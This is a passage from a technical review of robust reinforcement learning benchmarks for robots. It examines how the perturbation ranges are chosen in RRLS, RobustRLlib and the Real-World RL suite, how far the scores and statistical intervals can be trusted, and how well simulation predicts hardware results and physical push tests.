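The original experiments trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real remote-controlled race car and a real four-legged robot. Domain randomization with the same kind of safety limit stayed within the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR stayed within it on both. As and colleagues explain that an average over simulated physics can underestimate the safety cost in the real world. The four-legged robot completed every trial with SPiDR, but with RAMU it followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. The two algorithms had performed about equally well on simulated tasks from the Real-World RL suite, so the simulated tests did not predict this difference. However, RAMU ran with its default settings and might have done better with tuning.

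Tests on real hardware thus support SPiDR's good results, which is true of few other methods in these suites. The two sets of experiments are not fully independent, because Laixi Shi is an author of both papers. Even SPiDR exceeded the joint budget in about one drawer episode in six.

### A robot that works from images

The last experiment used π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations of two robot arms putting a battery into a computer mouse, then changed eight factors one at a time.

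At the highest level of each factor, the model kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 0.33 with blurred images. The size of the change to the image did not predict how much performance fell. Blur altered the image by about 13%, while a change in brightness altered it seven times as much and had almost no effect on performance. Blurring removes the edges that show where the battery is, which brightening mostly preserves.

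These figures measure how closely the arms' joints followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ended up in the mouse. A motor that corrects for extra weight can keep an arm on its path while the gripper drops the battery, so the score of 0.95 under changed gravity may overstate how well the robot would insert the battery. The score under blur could understate performance if the robot found another way to insert the battery, but this is unlikely to explain much of a drop to a third.

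### How the earlier benchmarks compare

Chen and colleagues compare RobustRLlib with earlier work in a table, reproduced here without RLlib, a general library that has no perturbations. The second column shows how many robust algorithms each benchmark evaluated. The third shows how many of four parts of the task each benchmark perturbed: observations, actions, dynamics, and rewards or costs.

| Benchmark | Robust algorithms | Parts perturbed | Latency | Semantics | Compound |
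|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite | 0 | 3 of 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| RRLS | 4 | 2 of 4 | No | No | Partly |
| ODRL | 0 | 1 of 4 | No | No | No |
| Robust Gymnasium | 4 | 4 of 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| RoAd-RL | 0 | 1 of 4 | No | No | No |
| RobustRLlib | 17 | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of the table's entries agree with the earlier papers, but some depend on definitions that favor the new library. The table gives RoAd-RL a zero for robust algorithms because it counts only methods that change how a controller learns. Mohan and colleagues implemented seven defenses and ran 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense, but their defenses clean up the observations of a trained controller. Mohan and colleagues had published a similar table, with columns for features such as a command-line interface and easy installation, in which only RoAd-RL got full marks.

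The table gives Robust Gymnasium too much credit for compound perturbations. The table's definition requires several perturbation sources to be active at once, and Gu and colleagues published no experiments that tested this. The table also omits OmniPiano, whose experiments did combine sources.

The 17 algorithms counted for RobustRLlib include RAMU, SPiDR and DR-PPO, which ran only on the humanoid and the drawer. They don't include M2TD3, which had the best worst-case scores in RRLS, or NR-MDP, which had the worst. The two comparisons share only domain randomization and RARL, so they don't show how M2TD3 would compare with ATLA-SA or RORL.

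## How are the perturbation ranges chosen?

Every perturbation suite needs limits, such as the mass of the heaviest torso and the friction of the most slippery floor. Robust reinforcement learning theory takes the uncertainty set as given, so it doesn't supply these limits. Designers have set them by watching where a controller fails, copying earlier papers, picking round percentages, borrowing from work on real robots and, occasionally, measuring a machine. These choices can determine whether a controller looks robust. Few published ranges describe how much a real robot varies.

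### Widening a range in steps

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose one physical quantity for each robot in the Real-World RL suite and gave it four ranges of increasing width.

| Quantity | Default | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole length | 1.0 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.3–3.0 |
| Walker's thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225–0.25 | 0.225–0.4 | 0.15–0.55 | 0.1–0.7 |
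| Quadruped's shin length | 0.25 | 0.25–0.3 | 0.25–0.8 | 0.25–1.4 | 0.25–2.0 |
| Humanoid's joint damping | 0.1 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

The first three steps supply the ranges for the Easy, Medium and Hard levels. The team chose which quantities to vary from its sweep of trained D4PG controllers, which avoids wasting tests on changes that make no difference. But the team gives no rule for turning the results into limits, such as stopping where a controller loses half its return. The results also reflect D4PG's weaknesses. Another algorithm might cope with long shins but fail when friction changes, and a test that varies only the shins would miss that failure.

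The ranges are also uneven, since the pole can become shorter or longer but the quadruped's shins can only become longer, up to eight times their default length. At that length, the knee needs about eight times the torque to push equally hard against the ground. If the suite draws lengths uniformly from the widest range, the average shin is 4.5 times the default length, and only about 3% of episodes have shins within 20% of the default. The same difficulty level also allows larger changes for some robots than for others. At the Hard level, the pole reaches 2.3 times its default length and the shins reach 5.6 times theirs.

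The published numbers for the humanoid's joint damping (the resistance of the joints to movement) look wrong. The default is 0.1, but the first three ranges start at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. If that default is correct, the Easy level makes the joints six to eight times as resistant as normal and never includes the nominal robot. The harder levels would then start closer to nominal conditions than the easier ones. A misprint seems more likely, since the first three ranges all center on 0.7. The paper has at least one similar slip in its worked example for the pole, which uses a range of 0.5 to 3.0 that matches none of the four steps. The default can't be confirmed from the paper alone, but a user could check it by loading the nominal humanoid and reading its damping. If it is 0.1, the change in damping might help explain why the humanoid did so badly at the Easy level.

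The speed of change also matters when a quantity varies between episodes. Under the suite's cyclic schedule, which imitates wear and replacement, the typical increase per episode is roughly a tenth of the range. If the increases follow the positive half of a normal distribution, a full cycle takes about 12 to 17 episodes, so the quadruped's shin length would reset about 2,000 times over the 30,000 episodes of training. Real parts usually wear out much more slowly, which would give an algorithm more time to adapt.

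### Ranges copied from earlier papers

Zouitine and colleagues give no physical reason for the ranges that RRLS inherited from Tanabe and colleagues and from Pinto and colleagues' RARL experiments. Their only comment on the humanoid's torso mass is that its wide range ensures a challenging evaluation. Some of the mass ranges are very lopsided.

| Mass | Default | Range | Range as multiples of the default |
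|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah's torso | 6.36 | 0.1–7.0 | 0.02–1.1 |
| Hopper's torso | 3.53 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.03–0.85 |
| HumanoidStandup's torso | 8.32 | 0.1–16.0 | 0.01–1.9 |
| Ant's torso | 0.33 | 0.1–3.0 | 0.3–9.1 |
| Ant's front left leg | 0.04 | 0.01–3.0 | 0.25–75 |

HalfCheetah's torso mass can fall by 98% from its default but rise by only 10%. If the test mesh leaves out the upper limit, as it apparently did in the IWOCS experiments, the heaviest torso tested would have a mass of 6.31, slightly below the default. The test would then include no extra load on the torso, even though the suite grew out of a project on cargo airships.

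The Ant has the opposite problem. Its torso can become nine times as heavy as the default, and its front left leg 75 times as heavy. The lowest of the ten mesh values for the leg's mass is 0.01, and the next is above 0.3, about eight times the default. The mesh therefore skips the moderate changes expected in a slightly different or slightly damaged robot.

Tanabe and colleagues point out that most of these ranges include the default value. The worst-case return therefore can't exceed the best return possible in the nominal environment. Hopper's two larger sets are exceptions, because its default torso is heavier than any in the range. TD3 trains only on the nominal Hopper, so these sets never test it under its training conditions.

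The force limits are the same for every robot, from −3 to 3 in each direction. If the unit is the newton, a force of 3 nearly equals the default weight of the Ant's torso but is only about 4% of the weight of the humanoid's torso. The limits differ between suites. In RobustRLlib's version of RARL, the adversary can push Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker with 5 newtons.

Copying ranges lets researchers compare new results with old ones, but the copies aren't always exact. In the one-parameter HalfCheetah test, Tanabe and colleagues varied friction from 0.1 to 4.0, and they had a separate "small" version that stopped at 3.0. RRLS uses the name of the larger version but the limit of the small one. Ranges also differ within RRLS. The mass of the humanoid's right foot reaches 8.0 in the two-parameter set but only 5.0 in the three-parameter set, so the set that is meant to be harder leaves out some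 of the conditions in the easier one.

M2TD3's inventors chose most of these ranges for their own paper, and M2TD3 then had the best worst-case scores on them in RRLS. Nothing suggests that they picked the ranges to favor their method. But a shared benchmark is meant partly to stop inventors from choosing the tests for their own methods, and RRLS partly defeats that purpose by copying the ranges.

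### Fixed percentages

Chen and colleagues used the same steps of 10% to 40% for gravity, body parameters and motor strength in RobustRLlib's running and hopping tasks. This method is easy to repeat and covers both increases and decreases. Nobody has to run a controller to find the limits, so they aren't fitted to one algorithm's weaknesses.

Using the same percentage steps for gravity and motor strength ignores what engineers already know about which changes are realistic. Gravity varies by only about half a percent across the Earth's surface, so a 40% change would matter mainly for robots used on other planets. A motor, however, could plausibly lose 20% of its strength through wear or a weak battery.

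Outside the running and hopping tasks, the steps are less regular. In one maze, the motor strengths for Q1 to Q4 are 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 0.6 times the default. Q1 and Q2 differ from the default by the same amount in opposite directions, so a lower score at Q2 might mean that strong motors are harder to control than weak ones. In another maze, Q4 cuts motor strength to a twentieth of the default. The door latch in the robot-hand task has two to five times its usual friction. An average over all tasks at one severity level therefore combines changes of very different sizes.

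### Difference or ratio

To rank changes by severity, designers must also choose how to measure distance from the default. For a quantity multiplied by $m$, one measure is the difference $|m - 1|$, and another is the absolute log ratio $|\ln m|$, which treats doubling and halving as equally large. The motor strengths in RobustRLlib's reaching task show how much this choice matters.

| Level | Motor strength | Change by difference | Change by ratio |
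|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.5-fold |
| Q2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5-fold |
| Q3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10-fold |
| Q4 | 2 | 1.0 | 2-fold |

Chen and colleagues rank the changes by their difference from the original value, so doubling the motor's strength counts as more severe than cutting it to a tenth. If they ranked by ratio instead, doubling would be the mildest of the four changes and would move from Q4 to Q1.

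For motor strength, ratios are usually a better guide than differences. A controller can compensate for doubled motor strength by halving its commands, but at a tenth of normal strength it would need commands ten times larger, which may exceed the upper limit. For a robot that carries loads, differences may be more natural because engineers think of cargo in kilograms. The choice of scale should depend on how the quantity affects the robot.

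The same problem affects random draws. The widest range for the pole in the Real-World RL suite is 0.3 to 3.0 times the default length. This is almost symmetrical by ratio, but a uniform draw produces a pole longer than the default 74% of the time. A log-uniform draw, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, would do so 48% of the time. RobustRLlib ranks the levels of its main test by difference but draws masses and motor strengths log-uniformly in its compound tests.

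### Ranges borrowed from work on real robots

Engineers who train controllers in simulation for real robots often use domain randomization, and their papers usually list the ranges they used. Chen and colleagues based their compound tests for Hopper on the list in *OmniH2O* (2024), which describes a system for controlling humanoid robots. They based the tests for Pusher on the list in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), which describes training a robot arm to push a puck across a table.

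RobustRLlib's ranges differ from the ones in those papers, although a caption describes them as the reference systems' own settings. In the table below, all values are multiples of the default except *OmniH2O*'s friction range, which gives the coefficient itself.

| Test | Quantity | Original range | Range in RobustRLlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Friction | 0.2–1.1 | 0.38–1.06 |
| Hopper | Mass of body parts | 0.7–1.3 | 0.81–1.17 |
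| Hopper | Motor gains (original) or strength | 0.75–1.25 | 0.84–1.14 |
| Pusher | Mass of the arm's parts | 0.25–4 | 0.03–32 |
| Pusher | Joint damping | 0.2–20 | 0.02–1,800 |
| Pusher | Motor gains (original) or strength | 0.5–2 | 0.18–5.7 |

Chen and colleagues thus narrowed the ranges for Hopper and greatly widened those for Pusher. They don't explain how, but the numbers fit a simple rule. An original range from $a$ to $b$ becomes

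$$[a^k, b^k],$$

with $k = 0.6$ for Hopper and $k = 2.5$ for Pusher. For example, $0.7^{0.6} \approx 0.81$ and $4^{2.5} = 32$. On a ratio scale, this moves each limit to $k$ times its original distance from 1.

The same two factors explain most of the remaining settings. *OmniH2O* adds random torques of up to 10% of each motor's limit, and Hopper's motor noise has a standard deviation of 0.06. Peng and colleagues added sensor noise of 5% of each reading's normal variation, and Pusher's sensor noise is 12.5%. *OmniH2O* gives its humanoid a push of 1 meter per second every five seconds. Hopper gets a push of 119 newtons for 80 milliseconds just as often, which changes the speed of its roughly 16-kilogram body by about 0.6 meters per second.

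Chen and colleagues may have adjusted the strengths to make both tests hard but not impossible, since Hopper falls over easily and an arm mounted on a base can't fall. That would be reasonable, but the limits would then depend partly on the intended difficulty of the tests rather than only on the robots. The adjustment also affects the finding that changed dynamics did the most harm. For Pusher, the factor of 2.5 made the sensor noise 2.5 times as large, but it increased the ratio between the highest and lowest damping from 100 to 100,000. A different adjustment could have produced a different ranking of perturbations.

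Even the ranges in the original lists don't reflect how much robots vary. Peng and colleagues drew the puck's mass from 0.1 to 0.4 kilograms, although the real puck weighed about 0.2. The range only had to include the real value and be wide enough to make up for their barely calibrated simulator.

Experiments by Peng and colleagues provide better evidence about which quantities to vary. A controller trained on all the variations moved the real puck to its target in 89% of 28 trials, while one trained on fixed physics failed all ten of its trials. The researchers then trained more controllers, each without one of the variations.

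| Training | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| All variations | 89% | 28 |
| Fixed mass of the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
| Fixed friction of the puck | 48% | 27 |
| Fixed time between actions | 29% | 17 |
| No noise on observations | 25% | 12 |

There were few trials, so the exact order is uncertain, but timing and sensor noise mattered at least as much as mass and friction for this arm. RRLS doesn't test timing or sensor noise, and RobustRLlib leaves both out of its main comparison.

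A borrowed range also depends on the paper it comes from. *OmniH2O* varies the mass of a humanoid's parts by 30% in each direction, while *OmniClone* (2026) varies it by 10%. *OmniClone* delays actions by up to 20 milliseconds, and *OmniH2O* delays them by 20 to 60. *ExtremControl* (2026) removes up to 2 kilograms from the torso or adds up to 5, and shifts its center of mass by up to 5 centimeters in each direction, half as far as *OmniH2O*. These differences may be justified, since the papers describe different systems, but there is no obvious reason to choose one paper's ranges over another's for a suite that tests a one-legged simulated robot.

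### Testing beyond the training range

If designers train and test a controller on the same perturbation range, a high score shows only that it learned to handle that range. To find out whether it can handle more extreme values, they can reserve some for the test. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer et al., 2018) describes a benchmark with separate ranges for training and for extreme tests.

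Chen and colleagues used the same approach for their humanoid and drawer tasks. For the humanoid, they kept *OmniH2O*'s training ranges unchanged and placed some test values just outside them.

| Humanoid | Training range | Extreme test value |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.2–1.1 | 0.1 |
| Mass of body parts (multiple of default) | 0.7–1.3 | 1.5 |
| Shift in center of mass | Up to 10 cm | 15 cm |
| Torque noise (share of motor limit) | 10% | 20% |
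| Action delay | 20–60 ms | 80 ms |

Only five of the humanoid's 31 conditions lie beyond the training ranges. Another 18 are on the boundary, six are inside, and two are nominal. The five conditions beyond the ranges change each quantity in one direction only, so the humanoid becomes heavier but never much lighter. The drawer task is tested more thoroughly, with 14 conditions beyond the training ranges that cover both high and low values of every quantity except delay. For example, the cabinet's mass varies by 20% in training and by 40% in the test.

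This method separates conditions covered in training from extrapolation, but someone still has to decide how far outside the training range to test. The boundary also differs between controllers. Plain PPO and RAMU trained only on the nominal versions of these tasks, so their training did not cover even the conditions in the middle of the range.

In RobustRLlib's main comparison, the amount of extrapolation also varies between tasks. For running and hopping, Q1 matched the training range of domain randomization. In one maze, however, domain randomization used dry friction of up to 7.5 newtons in training, while the test used 10 to 40 newtons, so even Q1 lay outside the training range.

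### Measuring a real machine

The most direct way to choose a range is to measure the machine that will use the controller. Chen and colleagues did this for part of their battery-insertion test. Logs from the real robot showed a delay of 83 milliseconds (five control steps) before it carried out a command, and noise of 0.020 radians (about 1.1 degrees) in its commands. They set Q2 to these values, so Q1 is milder than the real robot's conditions and Q3 and Q4 are more severe.

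An engineer can interpret these levels. A controller that fails at Q2 isn't ready for that robot, and one that fails only at Q4 has some margin. RobustRLlib's other tests have no such reference point. Hopper's Q2 level, for instance, doesn't correspond to any known machine.

One measurement gives a single value, so finding the limits of a range would require measuring many copies of the robot, or one copy over months of wear. That would suit the original aim of the Real-World RL suite, whose designers wanted algorithms that work on every robot in a factory. Some quantities are also hard to measure directly, such as the friction inside a joint or between a foot and the ground.

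Engineers can estimate perturbation ranges from the robot's motion. Peng and colleagues sent the same commands to their real and simulated arms and found clear differences in motion, which varied from joint to joint. They used the comparison only to show how inaccurate the simulator was, but engineers could also search for all the masses, gains and damping values that reproduce the recorded motion within measurement error. The spread of those values would give the range to test. Gu and colleagues let users set their own limits in Robust Gymnasium, so an engineer could enter the estimated ranges there.

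### A weak controller or an impossible task

Whatever the source of a range, it may contain conditions that no controller can handle. If a floor is too slippery or a motor too weak, even the best possible policy gets a low return. A low score therefore has two possible explanations. Let

$$J^*(p) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, p)$$

be the highest return that any policy can achieve in environment $p$. If $J^*(p)$ is high and a controller's return is low, the controller is weak. If both are low, the task is close to impossible.

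Worst-case scores are especially vulnerable, because no policy's worst-case return can exceed the lowest value of $J^*$ in the uncertainty set. Suppose a set contains two environments, with best possible returns of 1,000 and 100. Controller A gets 900 in the first and 100 in the second, while controller B gets 150 and 100. Both have a worst-case score of 100, although A is far better. Measuring each controller's largest shortfall from the best possible return would show the difference, since A falls short by at most 100 and B by up to 850.

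RobustRLlib's Pusher test probably contains some nearly impossible conditions. The top speed a motor can sustain is inversely proportional to the damping, so with 100 times the normal damping, a joint can turn at most about a hundredth as fast. About a quarter of the values in a log-uniform draw from 0.02 to 1,800 are above 100. An episode lasts only 100 steps, which leaves such a slow arm little time to push anything. Part of the large drop in Pusher's score may therefore come from the arm's physical limits rather than the quality of the controllers.

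Peng and colleagues' best controller, which had a memory, succeeded in 91% of simulated trials with physics drawn from the original ranges, so most of those conditions were clearly solvable. Chen and colleagues widened the ranges and changed the task, which means the earlier result can't show that most of their conditions are solvable. If they drew each quantity once per episode, only about 6% of episodes would have arm masses, damping and motor strength all within the original limits.

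A controller trained specifically for one condition would help tell the two explanations apart. If this specialist gets a high return, the condition is solvable, so other controllers' failures there can't be blamed on the condition. A low return is less conclusive, because the specialist may have failed to learn. For example, D4PG scored almost nothing on the humanoid at the Medium level of the Real-World RL suite, but Sampled MuZero later did better.

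Of the main suites, only ODRL routinely scores each policy against an expert in the changed environment. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained agents on each range in the Real-World RL suite. A high return there shows that most of the range is solvable, but not that every point in it is. Neither RRLS nor the main RobustRLlib comparison has an expert for each condition, so M2TD3's worst-case return of 274 on Hopper in RRLS could reflect either a poor policy or a nearly impossible combination of friction and mass.

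Training a specialist for each of the 1,000 points of a three-parameter mesh in RRLS would take 5 billion steps per task, at 5 million steps per specialist. Training specialists for only the eight corners would take 40 million steps, less than the 50 million that Zouitine and colleagues used to train one method with ten seeds. The corners would be a sensible place to start because they include the most extreme combinations of parameters, though they aren't always the hardest conditions.

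Training specialists would be manageable for RobustRLlib too. Chen and colleagues report that training SAC on Walker for a million steps takes 1.6 hours on an H100 GPU. If the other tasks took about as long, training one specialist for each of the 110 online conditions would take about 176 hours in total, or just over a week on a single GPU.

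## How far can the scores be trusted?

A suite's scores can be misleading even if every condition in it is realistic and solvable. They reduce thousands of simulated episodes to one or two numbers, which depend partly on luck in training and on what information about the test was available to each method.

### When the worst case and the average disagree

In RRLS, RARL beats TD3 on the mean worst-case score but loses to it on the average-case score. The two scores rank the methods differently only on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. On Ant and HumanoidStandup, RARL did better on both.

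Whether to use the average or the worst-case score depends on how serious a failure would be and how much an engineer knows about future conditions. A company with a thousand delivery robots, which loses a little money whenever one is slow, should look at the average. But the average is only meaningful if each condition is about as common in the test as in reality. RRLS weights all points of its mesh equally, so an almost frictionless floor counts as much as an ordinary one. The worst-case score doesn't depend on how common each condition is. It suits an operator who can't accept even one failure, such as someone flying a cargo airship over a town.

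A higher worst-case return is useful only if it is high enough for the task. On Hopper, RARL raised the worst-case return from the baseline's 69 to 170, but an expert scores about 3,234 under nominal conditions, so both controllers fail in their worst conditions. RARL's average return is also lower, at 276 against the baseline's 733, so even a very cautious engineer would have little reason to choose it for Hopper.

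*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends adding worst-case and tail measures to the mean for safety-critical tasks. Its tail measure is the conditional value at risk of a loss $L$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\rho(L) = \mathbb{E}\left[L \mid L \geq q_\rho(L)\right],$$

where $q_\rho(L)$ is the loss that a share $\rho$ of cases stay below. If the loss is the negative of the return and $\rho$ is 0.9, the measure on a 1,000-point RRLS mesh is roughly the mean of the 100 lowest returns, with the sign reversed. A single unlucky point could no longer decide the score, but a controller that failed in a whole region would still score badly. RRLS already measures the return at every point, so this would require no extra episodes.

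### Small gaps and noisy runs

Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce very different controllers. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's worst-case return had a standard deviation of 24,317 over ten seeds. That is 3.32 on the normalized scale, where M2TD3's lead over TD3 counts as 1. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that such large spreads prevent firm conclusions.

Dividing by a small gap also gives HumanoidStandup too much influence on the mean over tasks. One point of normalized score equals about 10% of M2TD3's return on HumanoidStandup, but 95% on Walker. RobustRLlib avoids this problem by using fixed reference returns that are far apart.

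A standard deviation shows how much single runs vary. The uncertainty of the mean is smaller and shrinks as researchers add runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes the two and gives the usual 95% interval for a mean, $\mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For the difference between two methods with $n$ seeds each, the interval is

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{n}}.$$

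Applied to the worst-case returns in RRLS, this formula gives the following leads for M2TD3.

| Task | Lead over TD3 (95% interval) | Lead over domain randomization (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,446 (1,796 to 3,097) | 2,303 (1,832 to 2,774) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,578 (2,306 to 2,850) | −180 (−801 to 442) |
| Hopper | 204 (118 to 290) | 29 (−103 to 161) |
| HumanoidStandup | 7,324 (−10,928 to 25,575) | 7,014 (−16,945 to 30,973) |
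| Walker | 2,100 (1,265 to 2,935) | 896 (−59 to 1,851) |

M2TD3 clearly beats TD3 on four of the five tasks, but it clearly beats domain randomization only on Ant. The Walker result is close to conclusive, and a few more seeds might settle it. On HumanoidStandup, even the sign of the gap between M2TD3 and TD3, which RRLS divides by, is uncertain. If M2TD3's true lead were exactly 7,324, TD3 would still come out ahead in about one in five repeats of the experiment.

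*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains how to calculate the number of seeds an experiment needs. Halving the difference that researchers want to detect quadruples that number. RRLS used ten seeds per method on both HumanoidStandup and Walker. By this calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the HumanoidStandup gap would take about 127 seeds per method, while the Walker gap between M2TD3 and TD3 would take about four.

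With very few seeds, the intervals become unreliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on eight tasks. After three seeds, the ranking of the methods was still unclear. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, which produced a narrow interval that the next 17 runs contradicted. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computed several kinds of interval from ten runs of one algorithm, and four of them did not contain the mean of 250 runs. An interval based on fewer assumptions did, but such intervals are often too wide to be useful.

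RobustRLlib's humanoid and drawer tests used only three seeds. SPiDR's lead over domain randomization on the drawer's joint-limit budget is too large to be explained by the choice of seeds, but close rankings in those tests are much less certain. For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling each method's five seeds 10,000 times. These intervals account for random variation between training runs but treat the tasks and perturbations as fixed. They show how much a gain might change if the team reran the same grid of tests with new seeds, but not whether it would carry over to other robots.

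*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting intervals and the sizes of differences instead of single numbers or pass-or-fail significance tests. It also favors the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Dropping scores makes sense when comparing training runs, since an engineer can discard a run that went badly. But dropping them across perturbed conditions would remove the failures that researchers are looking for.

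### What each method knows about the test

In RRLS, TD3 trained with one version of the physics, while domain randomization and M2TD3 trained on the whole range used in the test. Zouitine and colleagues deliberately left out robust algorithms that can train only on the nominal environment. They say these algorithms have firmer mathematical foundations but perform worse because they can't learn from other versions of the physics.

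There is a good case for giving methods the range of perturbations. An airship operator knows the heaviest cargo it will accept, and a manufacturer knows the tolerances of its parts. An algorithm that optimizes for the worst case also needs the range as an input, in the form of an uncertainty set.

M2TD3's lead over TD3 could come from a better algorithm, better information, or both. Domain randomization is a fairer baseline than TD3 because it receives the same information as M2TD3 and uses it in the simplest way. M2TD3 clearly beats domain randomization only on Ant. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, much of its lead over TD3 may come from practice on varied physics rather than from its search for the worst case.

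The same problem occurs in a milder form in RobustRLlib. DR-SAC trained on small changes in gravity, body parameters and motor strength, the same three factors that the running and hopping tests vary. It still had to extrapolate to larger changes, but it had an advantage over ATLA, which trained with false observations instead.

ATLA and ATLA-SA also received more training than PPO, the algorithm they build on, with about 5 million steps compared to 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets because the original ATLA experiments used them. Some of the gain over PPO could still come from the extra training, and running PPO for 5 million steps would show how much.

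### Training for the test

Because the RRLS test environments are public, a researcher could train a controller on the test's 1,000 combinations of masses and friction. A more likely problem is that researchers try many versions of an algorithm and publish the one with the highest score. Suppose 20 versions of M2TD3 are equally good on HumanoidStandup and each is trained with ten seeds. The highest of the 20 scores would be about 14,400 too high on average, twice M2TD3's measured lead over TD3. Retraining the chosen version with new seeds would remove this inflation, but it would not show whether that version works well only within the published ranges.

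Specializing in those ranges is good engineering if they describe the machine the controller will run. It becomes a problem when readers take the score as evidence of general robustness.

One remedy is to test with changes that were absent from training. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with disturbances to its joint torques. The tests introduced unfamiliar motor behavior, soft ground and altered feet. Controllers from all three seeds kept walking throughout a 60-second test. This suggests that training with one kind of disturbance can help with others, although the researchers who developed the method also chose the unfamiliar conditions. The organizers of a suite could go further by keeping some perturbations secret or drawing new ones for every evaluation.

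Another remedy is to search for each controller's own weak points, which leaves no fixed list to train on. In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) trained a separate attacker for each walking policy to push the simulated robot's joints and body parts with limited force. Such a search is good at finding failures, but a policy's score against an attacker may not predict how well the policy works on a real robot, which Khor and Weng also tested.

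### From the simulator to the robot

Khor and Weng tested policies saved at different points in two training runs. They ranked the policies in simulation and on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

In one experiment, 13 policies stepped in place without disturbance. The rankings from ordinary simulation and from the attacks both had correlations below 0.25 with the real ranking, and the correlation for the attacks was slightly lower. In another experiment, five policies crossed foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs, while in simulation forces of up to 20 newtons pushed the robot's ankles and feet. Whether these simulated disturbances appeared to predict reality depended on the reward. The simulated and real rankings matched perfectly under a broad reward that covered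 posture, joint movement and staying upright, but their correlation was −0.3 under a reward based only on how much the torso tilted and rotated.

These samples are small, and with five policies a correlation of −0.3 could easily be due to chance. The policies were also hard to rank, because they came from late stages of the same two runs and had similar training rewards. A suite that can't rank policies this similar might still separate a good algorithm from a poor one.

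Khor and Weng also tried a more pessimistic score. From the states recorded in simulation, they calculated the lowest mean reward possible if bad states became more common, within a set limit. This raised the best correlation to 0.55 in the undisturbed experiment, and from −0.3 to as high as 0.9 in the disturbed one. These results give some support to worst-case thinking, but the best figures depend on the limit, which they varied while the real ranking was available. A test on another robot, with the limit fixed beforehand, would be more convincing.

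*RoboLab* (2026) provides more favorable evidence from robot arms. Its simulated success rates ranked four policies in the same order as a real-world benchmark. However, the comparison used ordinary task success rather than scores under perturbation, and a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching.

Perhaps the closest test of a perturbation suite itself comes from As and colleagues, who compared SPiDR and RAMU. The two scored similarly on the Real-World RL suite but differed greatly on a real four-legged robot. Peng and colleagues' best controller did about equally well in simulation and on the real arm, but that was one controller on one task. This evidence is thin and conflicting, and it doesn't justify choosing a controller for a real machine by its suite ranking without testing it there.

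A suite's scores may not match performance on hardware if the reward leaves out something that can matter there. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) notes that policies can complete the same task but interact very differently with the terrain. Its hardware tests therefore measured how often the lower legs of an ANYmal-D robot touched a 25-centimeter step, using three training seeds per method and 100 crossings per seed. A suite that rewards only forward speed would not record those contacts.

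### Hitting real robots

Engineers have long tested balance by kicking robots or poking them with sticks, but nobody can repeat those pushes exactly. The RoboCup robot soccer competition uses a pendulum instead. According to *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024), the robot walks in place and must withstand three pushes. The robot's score depends on how far the organizers pull the pendulum back and on the pendulum's mass relative to its own. The winning robot withstood a 5-kilogram pendulum released from 90 centimeters away, more than double the runner-up's result.

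Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, used compressed air to drive a 6.4-kilogram ram into Digit, a humanoid robot. They hit it 36 times in total, testing three controllers. With its manufacturer's controller, Digit fell after a hit at 3.89 meters per second but recovered from a harder one at 4.23. With a partly learned controller, it had different results at nearly identical speeds, recovering at 3.214 and falling at 3.216.

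The robot was stepping in place, so its feet were in a different position for each hit, which may explain some of these results. Whatever the cause, testing only the strongest push in a range could miss failures at weaker ones. A single success is also a poor basis for ranking controllers. The controller that Weng and colleagues rated best withstood a momentum of 26.4 kilogram-meters per second, but the manufacturer's controller recovered from a hit of about 27.1.

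Weng and colleagues argue that tests should specify the ram's momentum rather than its force. The force of a collision depends partly on the robot, because a controller that gives way makes the contact last longer. Simulations usually leave this effect out. RobustRLlib's shove on Hopper, for example, has the same force and duration however the robot reacts. In many simulations the push also keeps its direction when the robot's body turns. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) instead tests real hardware with a device that applies a set force for a set time. This is closer to a simulated push, but the experiments covered only standing robots.

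There is still no finished standard. ASTM, an international standards organization, began the proposal *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* in June 2023. ASTM's *Matching Standards Under the Jurisdiction of F45.06 by Status* lists it as the only proposal of the subcommittee on legged robots, which has no active standards. Bowen Weng is the proposal's technical contact and co-wrote both the Digit and G1 studies, so much of this work comes from one group of researchers.

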